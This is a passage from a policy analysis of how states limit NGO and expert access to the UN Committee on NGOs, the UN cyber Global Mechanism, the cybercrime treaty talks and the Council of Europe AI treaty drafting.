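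UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026) also records Algeria's defence. Its delegate said that consultative status "is not a blank check" and carries explicit obligations. He said that four days was the standard period for such cases, that none of the members who later voted no had asked for clarification during it, and that the critics outside the Committee had not seen the full evidence. He also defended deciding by vote, saying that it prevents any one member from having a veto. That is a good argument, although a member that wants to keep an applicant out can already come close to a veto by asking questions. His reply on timing is weaker, because even if four days is customary, that does not explain why members had to decide on the day CIRAC's answer arrived. In July, ECOSOC elected Algeria's representative as its president by acclamation, according to UN Watch's *UN Elects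 Algeria President of Key Body Overseeing Human Rights* (2026).

The January decision had precedents, although CIVICUS Lens calls it unprecedented. The Swiss statement dates the last such measures to 2021, and Symank describes a more drastic case from 2017. Turkey asked the Committee to remove three NGOs that it linked to the previous year's coup attempt, on the ground that they no longer existed. The Committee agreed and voted that the duty to give reasons and hear a response did not apply. According to the United States, one of the three was still operating from New York.

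### Has the Committee become more restrictive?

The most systematic evidence on which NGOs the Committee defers comes from Steinert's conference paper *When Autocracies Dominate International Organizations*, which uses two new datasets of the Committee's decisions from 1998 to 2024. Steinert finds that autocracies have "effectively seized" the Committee and use it to systematically defer and reject liberal NGOs. In Steinert's theory, authoritarian influence over an international body depends on the body's subject, members and decision rules. Steinert compares the Committee with ECOSOC and many other organisations, and concludes that the overrepresentation of autocracies on the Committee explains the outcomes.

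The overrepresentation starts in the UN's five regional groups, which nominate candidates for the Committee's seats. When a group nominates only as many states as it has seats, ECOSOC has no choice to make. In April 2026, 20 states ran for 19 seats, according to ISHR's *Uncompetitive election lands 13 States with troubled relationship with civil society*. Only the Eastern European group had more candidates than seats, and Estonia and Ukraine beat Belarus there. CIVICUS rates 13 of the 19 winners as having closed or repressed civic space. Freedom House rates five as "free", according to Democracy Without Borders' *Repressive states secure most seats on UN's NGO Committee*. Pakistan and Algeria leave the Committee at the end of 2026, while China and India stay.

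Steinert's explanation fits these elections well, but Inboden's counts complicate it a little, because they suggest that autocracies may dominate the Committee without being the only states that use its methods. South Africa asked almost exactly as many questions as China, and India came third. Inboden describes India as a democracy that often sides with non-Western countries, and South Africa is the only newly elected African member that CIVICUS does not place in its two worst categories.

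Symank reached a much calmer conclusion. He did the research while on a fellowship at the NGO Branch, which gave him good data and perhaps some sympathy for the institution. He calculated the share of applications that the Committee granted and deferred each year from 2009 to 2017. The share deferred fluctuated without a trend, and the share granted rose slightly, with a peak of almost 49 percent in 2014. Meanwhile the number of new applications that the NGO Branch received rose from 143 to 747. Very long deferrals were also rare. Of the 231 applications waiting from earlier sessions at the start of 2017, 159 dated from 2016 and only 14 from 2012 or before. (Groups that had given up were no longer in the queue, as Symank acknowledges.)

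The two findings are compatible because Symank asked whether the Committee had become stricter overall, while Steinert asked which groups it blocks. A committee that approved hundreds of uncontroversial charities and delayed the same kind of rights group every year would produce both results. Symank himself notes that a few politically motivated deferrals would hardly change the totals. His work is good evidence against a sudden crackdown before 2017, but it cannot show that the Committee treated applicants fairly.

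It also cannot cover the years since. In 2026 the Committee recommended 28 percent of the applications before it, counting both sessions together as Symank did. That is far below the 2014 peak, but 2014 was an unusual year, and one low figure is not enough to show a trend.

Estimates of the disadvantage for rights groups are rough. Inboden cites a UN official who thought only about a quarter of human rights NGOs eventually get status. She also cites an ISHR estimate that these NGOs are 50 percent less likely than others to get a recommendation. In Devex's *For many human rights NGOs, UN access remains out of reach*, Openshaw says other groups have about double the chance on any given day. The last two are one estimate, since they express the same ratio and Openshaw co-wrote ISHR's guide.

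Committee members have reason to scrutinise applicants closely. Consultative status gives people passes to UN buildings and a platform under the UN's name, and some complaints about NGOs would be serious if true. In January 2026, after eight years of deferrals, the Committee had just recommended consultative status for a Philippine group that opposes organised crime when the Philippines announced that the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked. The Committee withdrew its recommendation and asked another question. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Joint statement at NGO Committee consultation with ECOSOC accredited NGOs* makes the narrower complaint that members repeat questions and ask for things the resolution does not require. The Committee's British chair also warned in 2026 that "prolonged deferrals" could damage the Committee's credibility.

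ISHR's Maithili Pai suggests limiting questions to the resolution's criteria, letting applicants answer online, and giving the secretariat a larger role in judging applications. But meaningful reform needs the agreement of the sitting members, including those that benefit from the current rules.

### Government-organised NGOs

Governments can also crowd out their critics by sponsoring friendly groups, often called government-organised NGOs. Resolution 1996/31 only partly guards against this. It excludes organisations established by a government body, but it allows an organisation to accept declared government funding and to have members designated by a government, provided that they do not interfere with its free expression of views. A group with private founders and a ministry behind it could meet these conditions on paper. The Committee that judges its independence is made up of governments,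 possibly including its own.

Members do ask groups about their independence, but not necessarily the groups where the problem is worst. China asked Peace Brigades International how it stayed independent while receiving government funds, and put the same question to a South Korean organisation that documents abuses in North Korea. The question is fair in principle, but no neutral body decides who has to answer it. None of the counts above separates government-organised groups from the rest, so they do not measure how many of the admitted groups speak for a government.

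### Technical organisations

A technical body applying for the first time has some reason for optimism. The committee recommended between 60 and 70 percent of new applicants in 2026 at their first session, and groups outside human rights do better than rights groups. But this optimism is an inference from a very mixed pool of applicants, because nobody has published a separate success rate for scientific or engineering organisations.

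Applicants that work on neutral subjects can still be delayed. In January 2016 China delayed the application of Engineers Without Borders, which works on basic infrastructure, because its website listed Taiwan as a country. Nationality may also matter. *Israeli organisation granted special UN status for first time since October 7* (Swan, 2026) reports that a special education charity was the first Israeli group to gain status since the Hamas attack of 2023. Israel complained in the Committee of bias against Jewish and Israeli NGOs, but the number of successful applicants cannot prove this unless we also know how many applied.

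Technical organisations are probably safest while their findings embarrass no member of the Committee. An engineering group can quickly correct a map on its website, but it has no comparable fix for test results that a government dislikes. If it publishes such results, its position starts to resemble that of a rights group. Whether AI evaluators could meet the formal criteria is a separate question.

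A long deferral can also keep a group out of other forums. Inboden describes Chinese diplomats trying to restrict various events at the Human Rights Council to organisations with ECOSOC accreditation, and states have used the same status as a basis for admitting groups to the UN's cyber negotiations.

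## The UN cyber negotiations: exclusion by a single objection

In the UN's talks on cybersecurity, groups with consultative status may register for the formal sessions, but a single state's objection is enough to exclude any other organisation. In 2026, objections kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that asked to take part.

The talks deal with how governments should use information and communications technologies (ICT), for example whether they may attack each other's hospitals or power grids through computer networks. As with AI, companies and researchers hold much of the knowledge, but here governments already treat the subject as a matter of national security.

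### From closed expert groups to a permanent body

The UN first discussed the subject in Groups of Governmental Experts, which had a limited number of member states and met in private. The General Assembly set up the first group in 2003 and the sixth in 2018, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute. A few outside specialists still took part. FIRST, a worldwide association of teams that respond to computer attacks, told states in 2026 that its members had participated in the groups as individuals since 2012.

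In 2018 the General Assembly also created an open-ended working group, which any state could join. It webcast its main sessions and published its drafts, but the vast majority of outside organisations could not attend the formal sessions.

A second working group, which ran from 2021 to 2025, began with a dispute over whether a single state should again be able to block an applicant from taking part. States failed to adopt a programme of work at their organisational session in June 2021. Mráz and Filipová explain that adopting the programme, which was not itself the problem, would have closed the session and made it harder for states that wanted better access to reopen the rules. The deadlock lasted until April 2022, when the chair proposed a compromise. Any state could still block an applicant, but the new rules encouraged states to object "judiciously" and invited them to tell the chair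 why.

In July 2025 the working group agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York in July 2026.

### The current rule

Under the Global Mechanism's access rule, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), NGOs with consultative status inform the secretariat that they want to attend. Other NGOs, businesses and universities describe their purpose and activities, and may attend if no state objects. An NGO whose application for consultative status is still before the Committee on NGOs can therefore be excluded by a single state's objection.

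Accreditation lasts for a five-year cycle. It covers the plenary sessions and the review conference but does not allow an organisation to negotiate. Accredited organisations can speak in a session reserved for them. In other sessions, they can speak after the states if there is time and the chair agrees.

An objecting state must inform the chair but need not give its reasons. The chair shares what she receives with all states, then has up to three months to consult informally on a way to admit the applicant. After that, she can ask states to confirm the accreditation only if there is consensus to do so, which the objecting state can block by maintaining its objection. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, point out that the applicant has no formal appeal. It can apply again in the next annual window, when a state can object again.

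On 20 July 2026, the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, told states how this procedure had first been used, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The secretariat took applications from 7 to 30 April, and states had until noon on 20 May to object. López circulated the objections in a letter on 1 June and then approached the eight states that had objected. She suggested, among other things, that they talk to the organisations in question. All eight reaffirmed their concerns, and the consultations did not lead to any additional organisations being admitted.

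### Counting the 2022 and 2026 rounds

Objections had already kept a body of incident responders and an industry alliance out of the working group in 2022, and Ukraine had objected to Russian applicants. But at least 71 organisations got in that year, while only 42 of the 92 applicants got into the Global Mechanism in 2026. The comparison is rough because groups with consultative status may be counted differently in the two totals.

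The published figures for 2026 conflict. They come from statements by governments and campaigners, from EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), which is the written version of a speech by the EU's diplomatic service, and from NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that applied and was admitted.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it probably counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92 applicants | The Netherlands, Chile, Hakmeh and Kaspar | Every organisation that asked to take part |
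| 70 applicants | EEAS; NAIIS, citing the secretariat | Organisations without consultative status |
| 50 kept out | The Netherlands, Hakmeh and Kaspar | Applicants that drew an objection from any state |
| 43 kept out | Canada, Ireland, EEAS | Applicants that drew an objection from Russia |
| More than 60 kept out | A youth representative | Possibly individual objections |

Switzerland accused Russia of vetoing "almost half" of the applicants, while the United Kingdom said more than half, because they used different totals. Russia's 43 objections are 47 percent of 92 and 61 percent of 70. The EU's delegate read out 50 of 70, although the written speech has 43 of 70.

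The other 22 applicants seem to have had consultative status. This is an inference, but it fits the EU's description of the 70 as those that applied "within the procedure". If it is right, and if none of the 22 could be vetoed, objections kept out 50 of the 70 organisations that could be vetoed, or 71 percent. López's account leaves some doubt about whether groups with consultative status were exempt from veto. She said that the secretariat had circulated all applications, including theirs, and she mentioned only one deadline for objections.

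The highest figure came from a speaker for the UN's youth constituency, who told the July session that states had objected to more than 60 entities, according to the UN transcript. Fifty is the better-supported count of organisations, and because several states can object to the same applicant, those 50 could well have drawn more than 60 objections.

Canada said there were more objections than in any recent UN cybersecurity discussions. That may be true of the second working group, but the first also kept out most outsiders.

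### Who objected and who gave reasons

Russia did not object to 7 of the 50 blocked organisations, so other states must have. One of the 7 was Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company. Estonia objected to it on behalf of the EU and published the reasons. Estonia's delegate told the July session that the company's group held a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, that the company had supported FSB work, and that the EU had sanctioned the group in 2023. In a separate statement, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, accused Russia's security services of using private companies to carry out cyberattacks.

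The United States said it had not objected to anyone. Western states did not try to exclude every Russian applicant. NAIIS got in, and so did MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains many Russian diplomats.

Russia gave only general reasons for its objections, after several delegations had criticised it. Its delegate cited the rule that outside organisations must be objective and must not politicise the talks. He said all the groups Russia had refused either made "unfounded political attribution" of computer attacks (claims about who carried them out) or spread propaganda against certain states. He also complained that other states had rejected Russian NGOs without explanation, although Estonia had already published its reasons for rejecting Positive Technologies.

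A single description is unlikely to fit all 43 think tanks, companies, universities and civil society groups. Poland's delegate said that it did not fit the University of Łódź, whose centre studies international law in cyberspace. The United Kingdom noted that six of the organisations had been accredited to the previous working group and contributed to it. Estonia argued that criticism of a state's conduct is a normal part of diplomacy and that the state can rebut it.

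Russia's description may fit some of the organisations. But security researchers publish attributions because identifying who is behind an attack is part of their job. If this counts as politicisation, states can exclude them for the work that makes them useful.

The EU's objection also rested on a political judgement, since it treated a company's ties to a hostile government as disqualifying. Russia could make a similar argument about the EU Institute for Security Studies, an EU agency among the 50. The clearest difference is that Estonia made a specific claim about one company, which other states could check and the company could dispute.

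### The case for leaving security talks to states

The objecting states did not argue for excluding everyone. China said it supported NGO participation in principle, provided they met the agreed criteria. Cuba wanted a balanced group of participants, and Nicaragua doubted that organisations campaigning against particular states could contribute impartially. Russia said outsiders' role should be "purely technical and advisory".

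A stronger argument for this position is that governments are responsible for national security and must keep any commitments they make. The need for candour also matters more when delegates are discussing weaknesses in their defences in front of companies that sell security products. The history of these talks offers some support, since the sixth expert group and the first working group both adopted reports by consensus in 2021 with few or no outside organisations in their formal sessions.

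But the second working group admitted dozens of organisations and also reached consensus, on its yearly reports and again in 2025, so admitting outsiders did not make agreement impossible. It is harder to tell whether it made the agreements better or worse, because the three groups had different members, mandates and political circumstances.

The other main argument against wider access is that it might give Western positions more weight, because outside organisations with the money and staff to follow UN talks in New York tend to come from rich countries. The signatories to Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) give a rough idea of the imbalance. About ten of the 37 are organisations from Latin America, Africa or India, and most of the others are European or North American. The American delegate did not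 help his own case for wider access when he told the session that "private, Western companies" had created the cyber domain and also champion freedom of expression.

But the working group had also included organisations from outside the West. The United Nations' *List of non-governmental entities* (2023) includes several Iranian technology companies and a network of Bangladeshi NGOs. The 2026 objections also affected organisations in Latin America, Asia and Oceania, and Mexico complained that under-represented regions had lost applicants. Blocking applicants does not necessarily make the list more balanced. A state worried about balance could instead pay for more organisations from poor countries to attend, which the access rule already encourages.

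Small states made the most persuasive reply. Rich governments can consult companies and research institutes at home. New Zealand's delegate said her small, remote country does not always have ready access to international experts. Kiribati said technical partners and regional bodies had helped write its national cybersecurity strategy and legal framework, and that states like it depend most on the kind of organisation being kept out. It accepted the right to object but asked objecting states to explain their objections. Mauritius also supported a role for outsiders, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and attention to where the outsiders come from.

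### Access in the 2025 bargain

States could have changed the rule when they designed the Global Mechanism. Canada and Chile proposed that states decide by majority vote, as a last resort, if they could not reach consensus on a disputed applicant. According to the *Position Statement* from interface, a European technology think tank, 41 states backed the idea. Interface also wanted objecting states to give specific reasons and the chair to inform the applicants and the public. UN Transcripts records a speaker in the working group appealing for better access rules on behalf of 24 organisations and experts who had signed a joint letter.

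The final text left out the majority vote and still did not require objecting states to give reasons. Supporters of access did get a few procedural improvements. The chair now circulates the objections to everyone, consults the states that made them, and reports back to a plenary where other states can comment. Under the previous rules, the chair could only share an objecting state's reasons on request.

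Access was one of the few questions still open in the last phase of the negotiations, along with the number of thematic groups and the name of the new body. All decisions required consensus, so any state that opposed access could hold up the permanent body that almost everyone wanted. Some opponents also called for a review of groups with consultative status, according to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025). A few delegations described outside organisations as proxies for states. Supporters of access had to work hard just to keep the existing rule.

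Global Partners Digital describes outside organisations as "a bargaining chip" in these talks. Its account shows that governments which favoured access accepted the veto to help reach an agreement, but it does not identify a particular concession they received in return. The final text also dropped earlier language on international law and a proposed group on the subject, so supporters of access had other losses to worry about.

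The organisation also correctly predicted that the veto would cause the same problems in the new body. The 2026 consultations produced a public debate and some reasons for the objections, which is more than the earlier rules had required. But they could not change the outcome, because a state loses nothing by maintaining its objection.

The text does not make clear whether organisations need accreditation to attend the smaller thematic groups it provides for. These groups meet in hybrid format, with some participants online, and the text notes that hybrid meetings are informal under UN practice. States that favour access take this to mean that organisations can attend without accreditation. Their opponents disagree, so the 2025 bargain left part of the dispute unresolved.

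### What negotiators lost and what still reached them

Hakmeh and Kaspar warn that many incident responders, security companies, digital rights groups and researchers would be absent from the July session. They disclose that objections had kept out their own organisations, Oxford Information Labs and Global Partners Digital. Global Partners Digital, which Kaspar runs, also coordinated the joint protest and produced much of the commentary on these talks. Their totals match those that governments gave, but they have an obvious interest in how serious the exclusion looks, as does the EU, whose own institute Russia blocked.

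Some of the absent organisations had relevant experience, and their absence was a loss to states that had relied on them. The EU institute had published papers, run training and organised side events during the working group, and Łódź had made written submissions. Four Italian organisations and two based in Estonia were also on the list.

Even so, there was plenty of technical knowledge in the room. Fourteen accredited organisations asked to speak in the session reserved for them, each for four minutes. They included ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and FIRST, which said that it had 874 member teams in 118 countries and supported the protest against the objections. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group, said that monitors can count guns and watch troop movements after a ceasefire but cannot watch computer code, so a cyber incident could restart a war.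 It thought the UN had not fully explored this problem and offered to help states develop ways of building trust.

Some contributions were closer to a government's position. MGIMO's speaker argued for legally binding agreements on information security, which Russia has long wanted, and NAIIS has said it will promote a UN convention on the subject. These views are legitimate, but they seem no less political than a legal analysis from Łódź.

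Organisations without accreditation could still reach delegates through written submissions for the Global Mechanism's website, side events and the chair's informal online meetings. More than 130 representatives of states, UN bodies and NGOs attended the meeting on 17 July, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Two accredited organisations gave presentations there, and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a digital rights network, delivered an abridged version of its published statement (APC, 2026).

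Nobody has shown how much of this material delegates used. Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that these channels are no substitute for a seat where states negotiate the text, but accreditation would not have provided one either. Accredited groups get a speaking slot, the chance to hear states explain their positions and easier contact with delegates between meetings. The EU described the July session as a week for discussing the main subjects and guiding the thematic groups, so absence probably mattered less then than it will when states start work on recommendations.

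### The dispute over the thematic groups

Specialists could contribute most in the two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping countries build up their defences. The groups first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. They are supposed to hear briefings from experts and draft practical recommendations for the plenary. States can nominate people to the pool from which the briefers will come, which could let in a specialist whose employer is on the list of 50.

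Canada, the United Kingdom, Colombia and many others hold that objections do not apply there. The wording of the access rule supports their position, since it mentions accreditation only for plenary sessions and review conferences. The United Kingdom also cited an informal meeting in May 2024 that organisations without accreditation had attended and addressed.

Iran replied that the rules apply to the Global Mechanism as a whole and that briefers should come only from accredited organisations. Russia went further, reading the rules to mean that outsiders may enter the thematic groups only as briefers, that all states must approve each briefing, and that experts may not appear in a personal capacity. A Russian objection in May would then also prevent an organisation from briefing states in December.

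China made the most careful argument. It said that if states want the thematic groups' conclusions to become part of the plenary's final document, the same access rules should apply to both, because otherwise the groups would turn into a workshop or a side event. This is a fair warning of a trade-off, since the more influence the groups have, the more reason states will have to control who attends them.

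López acted without unanimity on at least one related question, appointing four diplomats to run the thematic groups after finding broad support for her approach. Russia, China, Iran and five other states dissociated themselves from the decision, which they said required consensus. If she also lets in organisations without accreditation, those states may refuse to accept the groups' recommendations, and the plenary cannot adopt anything without their agreement.

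### The cybercrime treaty under different rules

Many of the same governments negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime under a less restrictive rule for outside groups. Russia initiated the convention, and a committee open to all states negotiated it between 2022 and 2024. General Assembly resolution 75/282 of 2021 let groups with consultative status register for the talks. For other organisations, the chair drew up a list and asked states whether they objected, much as in the cybersecurity talks. But the resolution left the final decision on participation to the committee as a whole, and it allowed the committee to settle substantive questions by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. An objecting state therefore risked being overruled. Canada and Chile's proposal for the Global Mechanism would have created a similar risk.

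States still agreed on a treaty. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got one on offences such as hacking and fraud. Rights groups had opposed such broad offences, but so had many governments, which could have rejected them without outside help. Critics disliked the final text despite their better access, and Global Partners Digital considers the convention a grave threat to human rights.

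The comparison has other limits. A criminal law treaty mainly concerns police and prosecutors, who may have less to hide from outsiders than the officials responsible for military cyber operations. The voting rule may also have mattered more than the access rule, since it weakened every state's power to block. The treaty talks do show that Russia and its allies could work in a process where one objection was not final. They may soon do so again. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that states will meet in January to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which he sees as another opening for Russia to seek control over information.

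## The Council of Europe AI treaty: open preparation, closed drafting

Canada and the United Kingdom backed an American proposal to exclude all outside organisations from the group drafting the first binding international treaty on AI. Less than four years later, in 2026, both countries criticised Russia for keeping outside organisations out of the UN's cyber talks.

The treaty is a Council of Europe framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union (EU). Countries outside Europe may join the treaty, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part in the talks as observer states without a vote.

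Outside groups helped prepare the treaty from 2019 to 2021 but were not part of the drafting group that began work in January 2023, so the open and closed stages can be compared within one organisation. The comparison is imperfect because the second committee was writing law rather than advice, and hard bargaining alone could have weakened the text between the two stages.

### How the rules changed

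The preparatory committee, CAHAI, studied whether states should write a treaty on AI and what it should contain. Only member states could make its decisions, but civil society groups, companies and academics could speak, submit text and join working groups, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). A public consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses, and that December CAHAI published a report on the possible elements of a treaty. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, who criticized the later closure of the drafting in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), wrote that civil society took part in all the meetings and made "substantial progress" without getting everything it hoped for.

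A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Outside groups attended its plenary and commented on a first version, the "zero draft". But from January 2023 a smaller group did the drafting, and only potential parties to the treaty (states and the EU) could join it.

| What outside groups could do | Preparatory committee, 2019–2021 | Treaty negotiations from January 2023 |
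| --- | --- | --- |
| Speak in plenary | Yes | Yes |
| Submit text | Yes | Yes, between drafting sessions and in plenary |
| Join the smaller groups | Yes, the working groups | No |
| Consult their own members | Open consultation | Difficult between published drafts, because the drafting group's papers were classified |

### A disputed decision

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association that attended as an observer, reports in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) that the United States made the proposal at the committee's September 2022 meeting. It says that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour, and that the minutes presented the proposal as approved although states had never formally approved it by consensus. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes similar reporting from the news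 site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which had an interest in getting an American signature.

The official documents suggest otherwise. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated the last day of the September meeting, includes a decision to set up a drafting group "composed of potential Parties", and its last item records that the committee adopted the list. In Council of Europe papers from later that year, the committee's Bureau, its small steering group, already treated the matter as settled.

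Both accounts could be true. If the chair presented a list of decisions at the end of a three-day meeting and no state objected, the committee had adopted the list, even if delegates had never agreed on the American proposal when they discussed it. The ICC's report on that meeting, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), does not mention a drafting group, so its observer either saw no decision or did not think it important.

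Six observer organisations complained to the chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, and asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to watch in silence. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session records that four member states supported letting outsiders observe the drafting more closely. Schneider replied that the committee had already decided, and invited the voting members to consider whether to revise the decision. According to the ICC, the United Kingdom and the EU suggested keeping the decision and everyone else agreed.

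Whatever happened in September, states did decide in January to exclude the organisations, which were present at the time. The disputed record still mattered because it meant that supporters of access had to persuade a committee that works by consensus to reverse a decision, when they might otherwise have needed only to block one.

Hoxtell found that the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had at first favoured an open drafting process. It gave way after some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States.

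Under the new rule, the United States got a seat in the drafting group despite having no vote in the committee, while the Conference of INGOs, which represents NGOs within the Council of Europe's own structure, was left out. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a group of NGOs complained that states had excluded the Council's own participants as well as civil society observers.

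### Leaks, speed and an American signature

Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and let delegates speak more frankly. Governments' positions had been leaking, which complicated the talks. Schneider gave the January meeting a different defence, saying that involving outsiders in a treaty had never meant opening every discussion to them, and that CAHAI's open work had already fed into the zero draft. He also promised that all participants would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within days of each drafting session, and could propose amendments before and during the next plenary.

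Schneider's argument is the strongest of these, because outsiders have the most influence before a draft exists and CAHAI had given them two years at that stage. The excluded groups seem to have valued that work too, since they asked the drafters in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) to use CAHAI's report as the baseline for the text.

Excluding observers from the drafting group did not prevent leaks. Statewatch published the zero draft and several governments' comments on it. In June 2023 Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* reported that some governments wanted to turn rights into vaguer "principles". Shortly before states agreed on the final text, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* named the four governments that wanted to exempt companies. Observers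 still attended plenaries and received drafts, so some of this information may have come from them. The leaks may also have come from delegations, in which case removing the observers could not have stopped them. Delegates may still have spoken more freely in the smaller group, but no one has published evidence either way.

The committee missed its November 2023 target and finished in March 2024. The EU caused much of the early delay. Its officials told Hoxtell they had deliberately slowed the talks until member states gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation started only the following spring. An open drafting group might have taken longer still, but outside groups did not cause the early delay.

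The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, on the first day it was open for signature. Hoxtell thinks the US is highly unlikely to ratify it under the Trump administration.

### Commenting from outside the room

Hoxtell's study is the main source on how the arrangement worked. He interviewed seven people online in July and August 2025: two members of the Bureau, a government participant, a Commission official, an AI expert, and one representative each of civil society and the private sector. That is a good spread of positions, but the study relies on one person for the perspective of all the NGOs, and the interviews took place more than a year after the talks ended.

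The committee had formally admitted 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry to its plenaries. They received drafts, as Schneider had promised, but Hoxtell found that the tight timetable left them little time to comment. NGOs often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegates acknowledged them. The private sector interviewee also complained that, because the drafting group's papers were classified, an association could not easily ask its members about a clause. In January 2023 the ICC had planned to share each draft with its member companies.

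The committee did publish drafts in February and July 2023, and Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* notes that in December the committee decided to publish another before the final reading. The public could therefore see the text at intervals, but not which state had asked for a change or what it had offered in return.

Hoxtell still credits civil society with several successes. The best known is Article 16, which requires parties to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it looks more like a product of the open stage. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September session, the zero draft already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment and followed most of CAHAI's ideas. In January 2023 Schneider proposed that the treaty include a general duty to carry out assessments.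 Outside groups may well have helped put that duty in the text and keep it there, but they didn't have to start from nothing after the drafting group closed.

Hoxtell, relying on the civil society interviewee, also credits them with a phrase in the national security exemption stating that exempt activities are conducted "in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law. But the idea was not new, since the September 2022 presentation of the zero draft had described the draft's exclusion of military matters as leaving existing human rights protection intact.

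The evidence of NGO influence is better for a passage on environmental impact in the explanatory report, the official commentary published with the treaty. Both the civil society representative and the Commission official described how the EU took up the NGOs' request. The government participant separately said that NGOs had changed wording in the treaty and especially in the commentary. This gain is modest but has some value, because the European Court of Human Rights could consult the commentary when it interprets the treaty.

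Some outside specialists got much closer to the drafting because the states-only rule did not exclude academics whom governments chose to send. Belgium's only listed delegate in September 2022 was Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven. Spain's delegation included Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional law professor who later chaired the committee.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, worked as a consultant to the secretariat. He had a central role in HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of an AI system, and presented it. HUDERIA was probably the most technical part of the project. In January 2023, states decided to keep it separate from the treaty and not make it legally binding.

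### Why companies said little

The drafting group also excluded companies, but they seem to have minded much less. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica all took part in plenaries at some point. Company attendance fell considerably after the committee published its July 2023 draft, which Hoxtell takes as a sign that the companies were content.

They had good reason to be. Companies wanted the treaty to match other rules, above all the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act, which was still in preparation. The ICC had worried that a compulsory HUDERIA might conflict with the Act, but states removed this risk at the January meeting. It soon became clear that the treaty would consist of broad principles for governments to interpret. American companies expected no new duties from it, and companies in the EU would have to comply with the AI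 Act anyway.

The rule therefore treated all outsiders alike but disadvantaged some much more than others. An organisation that likes the emerging text loses little by being excluded from the drafting. Several governments were already arguing for what the companies wanted, so the companies' silence does not show that they lacked influence.

### Whether the treaty should cover companies

CAHAI's 2021 consultation had already revealed disagreement over whether to regulate companies directly. Statewatch says the zero draft covered only AI systems operated by the public sector, while the ICC says it also covered private activities. The ICC is probably right. The official report mentions "additional requirements" for the public sector and records that some delegations wanted to concentrate on public authorities, a focus they would hardly have needed to request if the draft already had it.

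Those delegations spoke in September 2022, while observers were in the room. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. It had legal reasons, since Congress had not passed a general AI law and the Biden administration had limited power over private companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but allow states to opt out.

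Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the dispute reached a stalemate in the plenary in January 2024 and that the United States and its allies threatened not to sign the treaty. That month, hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter sponsored by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the six organisations that had protested a year earlier.

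The final text applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking other measures. The Commission secured a requirement that each party declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that parties have chosen differently. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

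Observers in the drafting group probably would not have got companies covered by default, though they might have got a tighter description of the "other measures", which is the kind of detail that a drafting group settles. They could not have given the American negotiators a law that Congress had not passed. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also thought attracting signatories mattered more than a demanding text, and the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. The press had reported the American position by the time of the compromise, and neither the reports nor the open letter changed it. This weakens the best argument that exclusion mattered, which is that secrecy made the position easier to hold. Washington did care how its position looked, since Hoxtell notes that the compromise spared it the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights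 treaty.

### The national security exemption

The zero draft excluded military matters because national defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit. Over the next eighteen months, states widened this exclusion into an exemption for national security, which can also cover intelligence work and some surveillance. Civil society groups had opposed such a broad exemption in January 2023 and again that July.

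This time the United States agreed with them. Its officials argued that a treaty open to any government should restrict national security uses of AI, partly because countries such as China would then be unable to join without accepting real limits. The EU could not agree because its member states, which regard national security as their own responsibility, had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually accepted the exemption.

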